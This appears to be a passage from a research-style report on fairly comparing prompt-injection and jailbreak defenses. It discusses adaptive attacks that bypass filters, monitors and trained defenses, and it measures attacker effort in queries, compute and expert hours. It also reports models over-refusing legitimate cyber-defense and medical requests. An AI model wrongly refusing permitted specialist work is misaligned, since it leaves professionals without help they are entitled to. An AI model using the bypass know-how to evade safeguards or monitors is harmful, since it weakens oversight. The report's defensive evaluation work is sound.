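|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Unauthorized action by an agent | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Unauthorized action by an agent | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Harmful text | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Harmful text | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | A fixed phrase in the answer | 100% |
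| Training | MetaSecAlign | Unauthorized action by an agent | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Unauthorized action by an agent | 90% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard | Unauthorized action by an agent | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Unauthorized action by an agent | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Unauthorized action by an agent | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel | A different task from the user's | Bypassed in every case |
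| Secret knowledge | MELON | Unauthorized action by an agent | 95% |

Static attacks had given very different results, with an attack success rate (ASR) as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they ran a static attack themselves. Two of the attackers had helped create defenses on the list. Sander Schulhoff published Prompt Sandwiching, and Chawin Sitawarin co-authored StruQ.

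As a group, people did even better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every one, while a single run of the search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The participants also didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, although they could watch what the agent did.

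Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs work only for some tasks, and an agent that has to decide its next step from an incoming email can't use them. Still, the results don't show that every kind of defense fails. (Five of the authors had also helped to design CaMeL.)

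### Why these figures do not rank the defenses

The table doesn't support a ranking with PIGuard at the top. Nasr and colleagues' warning against such comparisons applies here because the goals, tasks and attack methods vary from one defense to the next. StruQ's 100% means that a model printed a particular phrase, while PIGuard's 71% means that an agent did something its user hadn't asked for, despite a filter. The two figures don't show which defense would do better under the same test.

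The ranking of the defenses depends on the model, even among those tested on the same agent tasks. The next table compares results on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, both from 2025.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
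| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard looks far better than Spotlighting on Gemini, but the two are about equal on GPT-5 Mini. The static attack can't distinguish between defenses on GPT-5 Mini because it never succeeds on that model, even with no defense. A vendor who tested a filter this way could advertise a 0% ASR even if the filter did nothing.

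The same problem affects Spotlighting's 1%. In the detailed results, that rate comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist planted instructions. MetaSecAlign had a static ASR of 5% with no added defense, so Spotlighting accounts for at most 4 percentage points of the reduction.

The search results are also noisy. The test used 80 samples, which gives PIGuard's 71% a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the search varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, and they expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. However, Spotlighting seems to lower the ASR on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points, and more runs would show whether that drop is real.

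### Other tests of prompt injection defenses

Several months earlier, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested five defenses, including StruQ and its successor SecAlign. It scored how well the model performed the attacker's task from 0 to 1, since some tasks, such as summarizing a text, have no single right answer. The developers had reported scores of 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign against GCG, the gradient attack from the previous section. But the developers' tests relied mainly on one planted instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

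| | Developers' result | GCG with varied goals | GCG tailored to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The last two columns come from only 50 test cases, but the jump for StruQ is too large to be chance. Most of the jump came when Jia and colleagues gave the attacker more varied goals, before anyone tailored the attack. Reporting only the 1.00 would make adaptation look more important than it was here.

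Tailoring can also make an attack worse. Jia and colleagues adapted a simpler, handwritten attack to SecAlign, and its score fell from 0.06 to 0.04. Against the undefended model, it fell from 0.52 to 0.31, perhaps because the new version was about twice as long. Adapting an attack doesn't guarantee that it is strong, so testers should also run the original and count whichever works.

Five of the six authors had themselves developed DataSentinel, which they mention but didn't retest. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it five months later.

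The next step was to give every defense the same adaptive attacker. In April 2026, Geng, Yin and colleagues released *PIArena*, a platform that lets researchers combine any attack, defense and dataset it supports. Their own attack uses a small language model to rewrite the planted instruction in ten styles. If none works, the model revises the text based on what went wrong, for example by making it less conspicuous after a filter flags it. They tested eight defenses on 13 datasets against this attack and a fixed attack that combines several well-known tricks. The last column gives the average score on the user's own task when there is no attack.

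| Defense | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Score on the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer and SecAlign++ show how much a static comparison can mislead. PISanitizer looks slightly better under the fixed attack and does not reduce usefulness, but under the adaptive attack its ASR is four times that of SecAlign++. PISanitizer is Geng's earlier work, so the developers of a defense retested it and published the bad result. Attention Tracker has the lowest ASRs, but the score of 15% suggests that it also blocks most harmless material.

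Geng and colleagues also planted false facts in documents instead of instructions, so that a model using a document to answer a question would repeat the error. The attack worked 81% of the time both with no defense and with PIGuard. Under the 2019 checklist's rules, this doesn't count as breaking a filter that looks for hidden instructions, because the attack contains none. The attack belongs in a separate row of the coverage table.

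### How strong should the attacker be?

Few real attackers resemble the ones in these studies. Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually can't see whether a filter flagged it, let alone the confidence score that Nasr and colleagues passed to their search. A service can also ban an account after a few suspicious requests. A defense broken by hundreds of people competing for prizes might be good enough for a company whose attackers copy old jailbreaks from a forum.

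It still makes sense to assume an informed attacker, because many defenses are public, attackers can often buy or download the product and practice on it, and former employees know how it works. Secrecy also seems to help less than developers hope. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense, compared with 95% when the attacker had read the paper and the code. Carlini and Wagner found something similar in 2017 when they tested the detector that switches off random parts of the classifier. They trained a copy on different data and attacked the copy. With changes about 15% larger than a fully informed attacker needed, 98% of their altered images also fooled the original.

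Assuming attackers have unlimited effort is harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues extend this argument to defenses that take a day to break on a cluster of graphics processors, which they don't regard as real security. The argument is reasonable, particularly for universal jailbreaks, because one person can do the long search and share the result with thousands of others. But some attacks work only on one target, so each attacker has to repeat the full search.

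Which assumption is right depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a defense is secure, testers should put no artificial limit on the attacker. That approach is much less helpful to a buyer choosing between two imperfect products, since attack success rates may be near 100% for both. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a success rate of 100% with no defense, 100% with Prompt Sandwiching and 99% with Spotlighting. The buyer then needs to know how much effort each successful attack took, which testers have to measure separately. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a test of a spam filter whose model attackers can't access should look different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

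### Tailored attacks for one defense only

A comparison is unfair if one defense faces an attack designed for it and its rival faces a generic one. On one benchmark, Jia and colleagues found that Prompt Guard and Attention Tracker both missed none of the attacks when the attack was an existing, handwritten one. Attention Tracker also raised no false alarms, whereas Prompt Guard flagged 89% of the harmless texts. Attention Tracker missed 96% of the attacks tailored to it, but Prompt Guard faced only the handwritten attack. Jia and colleagues don't rank the two, but a careless reader might compare that 96% with Prompt Guard's 0% and conclude that Prompt Guard is better.

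Testing some defenses more thoroughly than others probably favors closed products. Researchers can study an open defense, calculate its gradients and run it as often as they like, so open defenses attract most of the tailored attacks. A closed defense with secret code and a limit on queries may keep its low attack success rate only because nobody has attacked it as thoroughly. If buyers compare the published figures, developers who open their work to scrutiny are ranked lower for doing so.

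Giving both defenses the same adaptive attack, as Geng and colleagues did, removes part of this bias but doesn't make the test equally hard for both. Their attack succeeded 45% of the time against DataSentinel, which Nasr and colleagues had bypassed in every case with an attacker trained on that defense. The attack's 21% success rate against SecAlign++ may mean that the defense is strong or that the attack is poorly suited to it. In Nasr and colleagues' test, which used a different model and different tasks, attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a closely related defense.

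A fairer method is to have the same team spend the same time designing attacks for each defense, then run every attack against every defense. An attacker's goal counts against a defense if any attack achieves it. The strongest attacks against each defense will differ, but each defense will have faced a serious attempt to break it. Developers comparing their own defense with a competitor's are poorly placed to be that team, because they gain from trying harder to break the competitor's.

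### What a static set can still show

A bad result on a static attack set is informative even though a good one isn't, so for a buyer's purposes Carlini and colleagues are too harsh in saying that tests with non-adaptive attacks have very limited use. In Geng and colleagues' test, PromptArmor let a fixed, well-known attack through 58% of the time, and there is little need to design a better attack to see that it has a problem. Static tests on Gemini likewise showed that Spotlighting lowered the ASR by only 2 points compared with no defense.

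A static set of attacks is also useful for checking updates. After a developer changes a filter, rerunning last month's list shows quickly and with little effort whether the filter now misses attacks it used to catch. Many attackers also copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks, and a recent list of attacks from real traffic is a reasonable way to measure that value. The same strengths and limits apply to leaderboards built on fixed attacks.

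A static result is useful in a comparison only alongside the undefended model's attack success rate (ASR), as the zeros for GPT-5 Mini show. It also needs the dates of the attack list and of the last change to the defense, since an old list favors newer defenses.

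## Giving every defense an attacker of equal means

Testers usually control for an attacker's effort by allowing the same number of queries against each defense, such as ten per goal. But ten queries can take very different amounts of work. One attacker pastes a request into ten prewritten jailbreak templates. Another uses a language model to write a better prompt based on each refusal. A third runs a copy of the target model more than a hundred times to choose each change in wording.

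In computer security, the effort needed to break a system is called its work factor. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values and a six-digit PIN has a million. An attacker who can try every value will break both, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% for each, but the longer PIN takes up to a hundred times as much work.

The work factor of a PIN is simple arithmetic, but nobody can calculate it for a language model or a filter, because nobody knows the best attack. Testers can measure only the effort their own attacks took. Someone may later find an attack that takes less effort, so the measured effort is an upper limit on what an attacker needs.

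### Counting computing instead of queries

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the effort behind a jailbreak in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. The cost of running a language model is roughly:

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the word fragments it reads or writes. The cost of a try includes the target's reply, the judge's reading of that reply and, in some attacks, a third model's work on the next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks:

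- JailBroken applies one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random. It uses only the target and the judge.
- PAIR has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, so it uses all three models.
- GCG, the gradient attack from earlier sections, tests 128 candidate changes on the target at each step, which makes it by far the most expensive.

Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and stopped at the first success. For each step limit, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated the average computing used per request and the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. Plotting that share against the average computing gives a risk-compute curve. They summarize the curve by the computing needed to reach 50% success, which is infinite if the attack never reaches that rate.

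JailBroken, PAIR and GCG all succeeded on every request within ten steps against the base version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model without safety training. To reach a 50% success rate, JailBroken needed 9.2 TFLOPs, PAIR needed 11.2 and GCG needed 59.3. A test that counted only queries would rate the three attacks as equal despite this difference in compute.

The next table gives results for five open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, and SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

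| Model | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% | GCG, ASR | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | JailBroken, ASR | JailBroken, TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 33.9 | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 38.9 | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 31.3 | 36% | Not reached | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 | 67% | 189.0 | 83% | 24.5 |

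Under PAIR, the two smallest models have nearly the same ASR, 99% and 97%, but the 3B model takes about 2.2 times as much compute to reach 50%. The ASR doesn't show this difference because PAIR succeeds almost every time by the tenth try against both models. The difference still wouldn't deter anyone, since a full run of PAIR on 200 requests took at most an hour on one graphics card, or about 18 seconds per request.

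The extra safety training of Qwen3-4B lowered the ASR under PAIR from 98% to 75% but raised it under GCG from 36% to 67%, so which version is safer depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this is because SafeRL was trained on attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which had 500 in the Llama 2 comparison described earlier, so "not reached" may only mean that the search ended too soon.

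An attacker who can choose among the three attacks would not pick GCG against either version. JailBroken needs the least compute to reach 50% ASR on both, at 21.2 TFLOPs for the original and 24.5 for SafeRL. The highest ASR from any of the three attacks was 98% for the original and 83% for SafeRL. SafeRL is slightly better against this attacker, even though it does worse under GCG.

Averaging over all requests also hides weak spots. Under JailBroken, reaching 50% on SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

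### Whose computing counts?

Counting the compute used to run the target model makes large models look harder to break. GCG needs 20 times as much compute to reach 50% ASR on Qwen2.5 7B as on Qwen2.5 0.5B. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each run of it takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold increase could therefore appear even if GCG broke both models after the same number of steps. The drop in ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG.

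The target model's size matters less under PAIR because the attacker model and the judge use the same compute per try whatever the target. The 3B model's own replies add at most about 1.6 TFLOPs per try compared with the 0.5B model's, or 16 over ten tries. The gap between the two models is 18.4 TFLOPs, so at least part of it must come from something else, most likely extra tries.

The attacker may not pay for the target's computing. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet pays a price per token, which need not rise with the model's size. An attacker can also search on a small model and try the results on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and the text it found worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. Searching beyond the first few steps barely helped.

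Counting the judge's computation raises a similar problem. By the formula, a 0.5B model uses 0.25 TFLOPs to write a 250-token reply, while an 8B judge uses 32 to read 2,000 tokens. A person could read the reply instead and use no computing. These token counts are close to the averages given in *Risk Under Pressure*, yet the total it reports for JailBroken on this model is only 8.2 TFLOPs, less than one judgment would take. Either the stated lengths or the totals must be wrong, so the absolute figures are unreliable. Large differences between models under the same attack are probably safer to use. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested no attacks tailored to a particular defense, and such attacks could lower all the figures.

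AI companies count computing in yet another way. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, which would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure covers only one part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacker models, so it doesn't mean Astra was tested less.

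### Expert hours

When people attack a defense by hand, the natural unit for measuring their effort is working time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, published such measurements in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and over 7 hours to find one in another system released six months later.

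The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That conclusion is too strong because it rests on only two systems, which AISI doesn't name. The expert who tested them broke the first with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the second, so the 40-fold difference partly reflects the extra work of developing an attack rather than looking one up.

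Differences within a single generation can be almost as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, said one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer could report a 30-fold difference just by changing the topic of the test. Recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

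Luck adds more uncertainty. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. The time to the first success would then vary so much that, with one search per system, a measured 42-fold difference (7 hours against 10 minutes) would give a 90% interval of about 2-fold to 800-fold for the true difference. Real searches are less random than this because experts learn as they go. The second system was probably harder to break, but reliably estimating how much harder would require several searches by different people.

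Experts also improve between tests. Davies said the team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. The team could therefore probably do more in an hour in 2025 than in 2024, which would make the measured improvement in defenses too small. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack, but it gives no measurement.

Two newer results don't simply extend the trend, because they can't be compared directly with the 7 hours for biology. Both concern hacking, and the testers' access differed in at least one. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report from May, reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. By the summer, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says these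 were "often developed within hours". But the testers in those rounds could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't.

Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is encouraging, but nobody can compare it with the earlier results without knowing how many hours the companies spent.

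Expert hours also leave out automated help. The Star reports that AISI's team used a custom algorithm to attack another system with thousands of prompts. Counting only the time people spent working would miss most of that effort. There is also no general way to convert computing into expert time. OpenAI's huge automated search and AISI's few hours of work both produced universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

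### Choosing a unit for the threat

Each unit suits some attackers and misrepresents others.

| Unit of effort | Attacker it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Someone limited by the number of messages they can send | Treats a copied prompt and a long search as equal |
| Computing | Someone running automated attacks on their own hardware | Makes larger targets look harder to break |
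| Expert hours | A skilled person inventing a universal jailbreak | Depends on the person, their tools and luck |
| Dollars | A criminal who can buy access, computing and labor | Prices change quickly |
| Bounty | A large group of strangers with varied skills | An unclaimed reward may mean that few people tried |
| Banned accounts | A user of a hosted service who needs an account | Doesn't apply to downloaded models or planted instructions |

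Dollars are the easiest unit for a buyer to understand because they can combine several kinds of effort. FAR.AI, for example, found no universal jailbreak of two leading models for less than an estimated cost of about $14,000. Such an estimate depends on what the testers charge for an expert's time, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same prices.

A bounty is a reward for anyone who breaks the defense. If many capable people try and nobody claims a $10,000 reward, breaking the defense probably costs them more than that, or they have better uses for their time. A criminal who expects to steal a million dollars may still find the attack worthwhile. Prize pools are harder to interpret because they can cover many targets, as the $20,000 in prizes at Nasr and colleagues' competition did, so the total isn't the price of breaking any one defense.

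Account bans can make an attack hard to carry out even when each try takes little effort. Suppose an attack works on 1% of tries, a monitor flags 30% of tries, and the company bans an account after three flags. The attacker needs about 100 tries on average, and an account lasts about 10, so one success uses up about ten accounts. Researchers who test with an account that the company never bans would overlook this. The protection is weak if new accounts are free and strong if each one requires a verified identity.

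Bans matter most for long tasks. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, so if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns. That is true if a failure forces the attacker to start over. With a 90% chance of success at each of 50 turns, about 0.5% of attempts would get through, so the attacker would need about 200 attempts. But an attacker who can retry a failed turn would need only about 56 turns in all. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on bans or some other penalty for failed turns.

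### Several budgets, and curves that cross

After choosing a unit, a tester should report results at several budgets, preferably as a curve. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra plots how often the model withstands every attempt as the number of attempts grows. It also tests prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan and gives estimates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts per scenario. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

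Capability tests of AI agents have the same problem with fixed budgets. In a 2026 post, AISI reported that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. A fixed limit can likewise make an attacker that uses AI agents look weaker than it is.

Averaging effort over only the successful attacks can make the better defense look worse. Suppose attackers break one defense on 90 of 100 goals, after five tries on average, and another on only 2, both on the first try. By this average, the first defense looks five times as hard to break, although the second is far stronger. A curve of success rate against effort avoids this error because it also counts the goals on which the attacker failed.

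Curves can also cross. Here is an invented example of two filters tested at four budgets:

| Attacker's budget per goal | ASR, filter A | ASR, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | 10% |
| $10 | 8% | 14% |
| $100 | 35% | 20% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 26% |

Filter A is better against attackers who spend $10 or less, and filter B is better against those who spend $100 or more. A vendor of either filter could choose a budget at which its own product does better. A homework helper whose users try a trick or two and give up would do better with A, while a company that worries about a few well-funded attackers would do better with B. A buyer who faces both kinds of attacker has to compare the harm from many successful low-budget attacks with the harm from a few successful high-budget ones.

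Ehghaghi and colleagues found that under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B was safer than SafeRL when the attacker used little compute, but SafeRL was safer when the attacker used more. SafeRL does better on both the compute needed to reach a 50% attack success rate and the final attack success rate, so neither figure shows that it is weaker than the original against low-compute attacks.

Before relying on a crossing, a buyer should check the margins of error on both sides. If the figures for filters A and B came from 100 goals, the 54-point gap at $1,000 is unlikely to be chance, so the test would support B against well-funded attackers. The 6-point gap at $10 could easily be chance, so the test would leave the choice at that budget open.

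## Counting false alarms, lost usefulness, delay and computing cost

A filter can look strong against attackers with any budget just by flagging more content of every kind. A comparison therefore also has to measure the burden each defense places on legitimate users and the people who run the service.

### Matching the false positive rate

Suppose one filter catches 90% of attacks and flags 3% of harmless messages, while another catches 80% and flags 0.5%. These figures don't show which filter is better, because the second might catch 95% of attacks if its operator also let it flag 3% of harmless messages.

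1. Collect harmless messages that resemble the service's traffic, run both filters on them, and record the scores.
2. Choose a false positive rate that the service can tolerate, such as 0.1%.
3. For each filter, find the score that only 0.1% of the harmless messages reach. With 100,000 messages, this is the score of the 100th most suspicious one, and it becomes the filter's threshold.
4. Check both thresholds on a fresh set of harmless messages.
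5. Run the same attacks against both filters at these thresholds and compare the detection rates.

The set of harmless messages has to be large. In a set of 1,000, 0.1% is a single message, so the threshold depends on luck. If a filter flags 100 of 100,000 fresh harmless messages, its true false positive rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. If a product gives a verdict but no score, testers can adjust the other filter to match the product's false positive rate.

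Default thresholds are a poor substitute for this procedure. A score of 0.5 can mean different things in different filters, so a comparison at default thresholds partly measures how cautious each vendor was when setting the default. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same prompt injection detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. For a detector released by Protect AI, the same rule gave a threshold of 0.002 instead of the default 0.5. At the default, the detector caught 86% of attacks and flagged 22% of a set of harmless prompts about security. At 0.002, it caught 91% and flagged 32%.

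AUC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it mostly reflects performance at false positive rates above 1%, which many services can't tolerate. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, and false positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of its width. In that range, a filter that catches every attack gains at most 0.01 of area over one that catches none.

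In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. On recorded AgentDojo runs, its AUC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the monitor's released decision rule, the Llama version caught 90% of hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of the 392 harmless ones, while the Claude version caught 88% and flagged 3.8%. Someone who saw only the AUCs would have expected similar false alarm rates.

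Readers often can't see such a difference because many developers don't publish the false positive rate at the threshold in use. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which covers defenses against hostile documents planted in material that a model searches, found 12 defenses with no such rate reported.

Defenses matched on false positive rate can also stop matching after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies filters that read a model's internal activations and keep their old threshold when the developer updates the model. It counts a filter as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. Testers should therefore repeat the matching after every update.

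### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, 100 of which are attacks. A strict filter catches 75 of the attacks but also flags 2% of the harmless messages, or about 20,000. A lenient filter catches 40 attacks and flags 0.1% of the harmless messages, or about 1,000.

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 40% |
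| False alarms per day | About 20,000 | About 1,000 |
| Attacks caught per day | 75 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 3.8% |

With d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate, a for the number of attacks and b for the number of harmless messages, the calculation is:

precision = d × a ÷ (d × a + f × b)

Because b is about 10,000 times as large as a, the false positive rate mostly determines the precision. Even if the strict filter caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise only to 0.5%.

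The argument comes from research on detecting break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, about 20 of which contain traces of that day's two intrusions. With perfect detection, about two thirds of alarms would be real if the false alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real if it were 1 in 1,000. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare an event is when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson believed, but did not show, that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

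Overestimating how common attacks are can make a monitor look much better. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching misbehaving agents, reports that its best monitor detects 95.4% of cases with a false positive rate of 5.6%. It calculates a precision of 60% "even at realistic base rates". That calculation uses a base rate of 8.1%, the share of misbehaving agents in its test set. If 1 agent run in 1,000 went wrong, the precision would be about 1.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of attack rates, since operators rarely know the true one.

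Precision matters most when a person has to read every alert. If the lenient filter instead blocks messages automatically, it refuses 1 harmless message in 1,000, which many services could accept even though 96% of the refusals are mistakes.

False alarm rates also need a stated unit, such as per message or per conversation. If each message in a harmless 20-message conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of these conversations will be interrupted. Two vendors with equally good filters could therefore report 0.1% and 2%.

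### The choice of harmless requests

Two filters can have similar false alarm rates on one set of harmless requests and very different rates on another. Shire and Kim tested their detectors on ordinary prompts, security-related prompts from public collections, and prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. The table compares a fine-tuned language model with a simpler classifier based on word frequencies, both at a threshold of 0.5.

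| Harmless prompts | Flagged by the language model | Flagged by the word-frequency classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| Security-related, from public collections (872) | 31% | 46% |
| Written to resemble attacks (600) | 48% | 33% |

The language model raises fewer false alarms on the first two sets and more on the third. A service's false positive rate depends on its mix of users, so none of these rates predicts it. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts resembled the public security-related ones and the rest were ordinary, the language model's false positive rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.8%.

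A vendor can improve a filter's score on purpose-written prompts without helping many users. When Shire and Kim added harmless but attack-like prompts to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the purpose-written set but remained common on the public one. Testers should include requests from real users, even if purpose-written ones are easier to collect.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases are used. At a 2% attack rate, one of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had a precision of 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary agent sessions and 3.9% when they were sessions chosen to look suspicious. The threshold and the number of attacks were the same both times.

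Models are most likely to mistakenly refuse specialists who use some of the same words as attackers in their ordinary work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber defense competition and found that models refused 12.2% of them. Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar prompts without such words.

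Biologists and doctors have the same problem. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the model often refused standard diagnostic cases and medical exam questions. The refusal rates were well above the average Anthropic reports, which is under 5% of sessions. The study could not determine whether Anthropic's biology filter was responsible. Both figures could be correct, since doctors may encounter refusals far more often than the average user.

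A high refusal rate on biology requests doesn't mean that a model is refusing the right ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. A model might refuse a routine task that contains alarming keywords but miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 expert-selected prompts into three levels of risk so that testers can see whether refusals are concentrated on the dangerous ones.

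### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on refusals, computing and red-teaming for two generations of its filters against universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter for inputs and another for outputs. A language model generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. Their best-known results come from two different systems.

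| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | About 4,700 hours of human red teaming by an estimated 183 active participants | Automated jailbreaks |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Over 95% of attempts blocked, compared with 14% without the filters |
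| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model, on 5,000 conversations |
| Extra computing | Higher than for the later system | 23.7% of the cost of running the model |

The thousands of hours of red teaming and the 0.38% figure come from different systems, so quoting them together is misleading. The prototype that withstood the red team refused almost half of all traffic. The 0.38% comes from the usable system, which the red team never attacked. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but it is easy to miss in their summary. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38 points amount to about 19 conversations, so the margin of error is nearly 0.2 points either way.

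In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a next-generation "exchange classifier" that reads the model's reply together with the user's prompt. This makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a harmful reply, but it takes 50% more computing. The final system needs less computing because it uses a probe, a very simple classifier that reads activations the model has already computed. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter.

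In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
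| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

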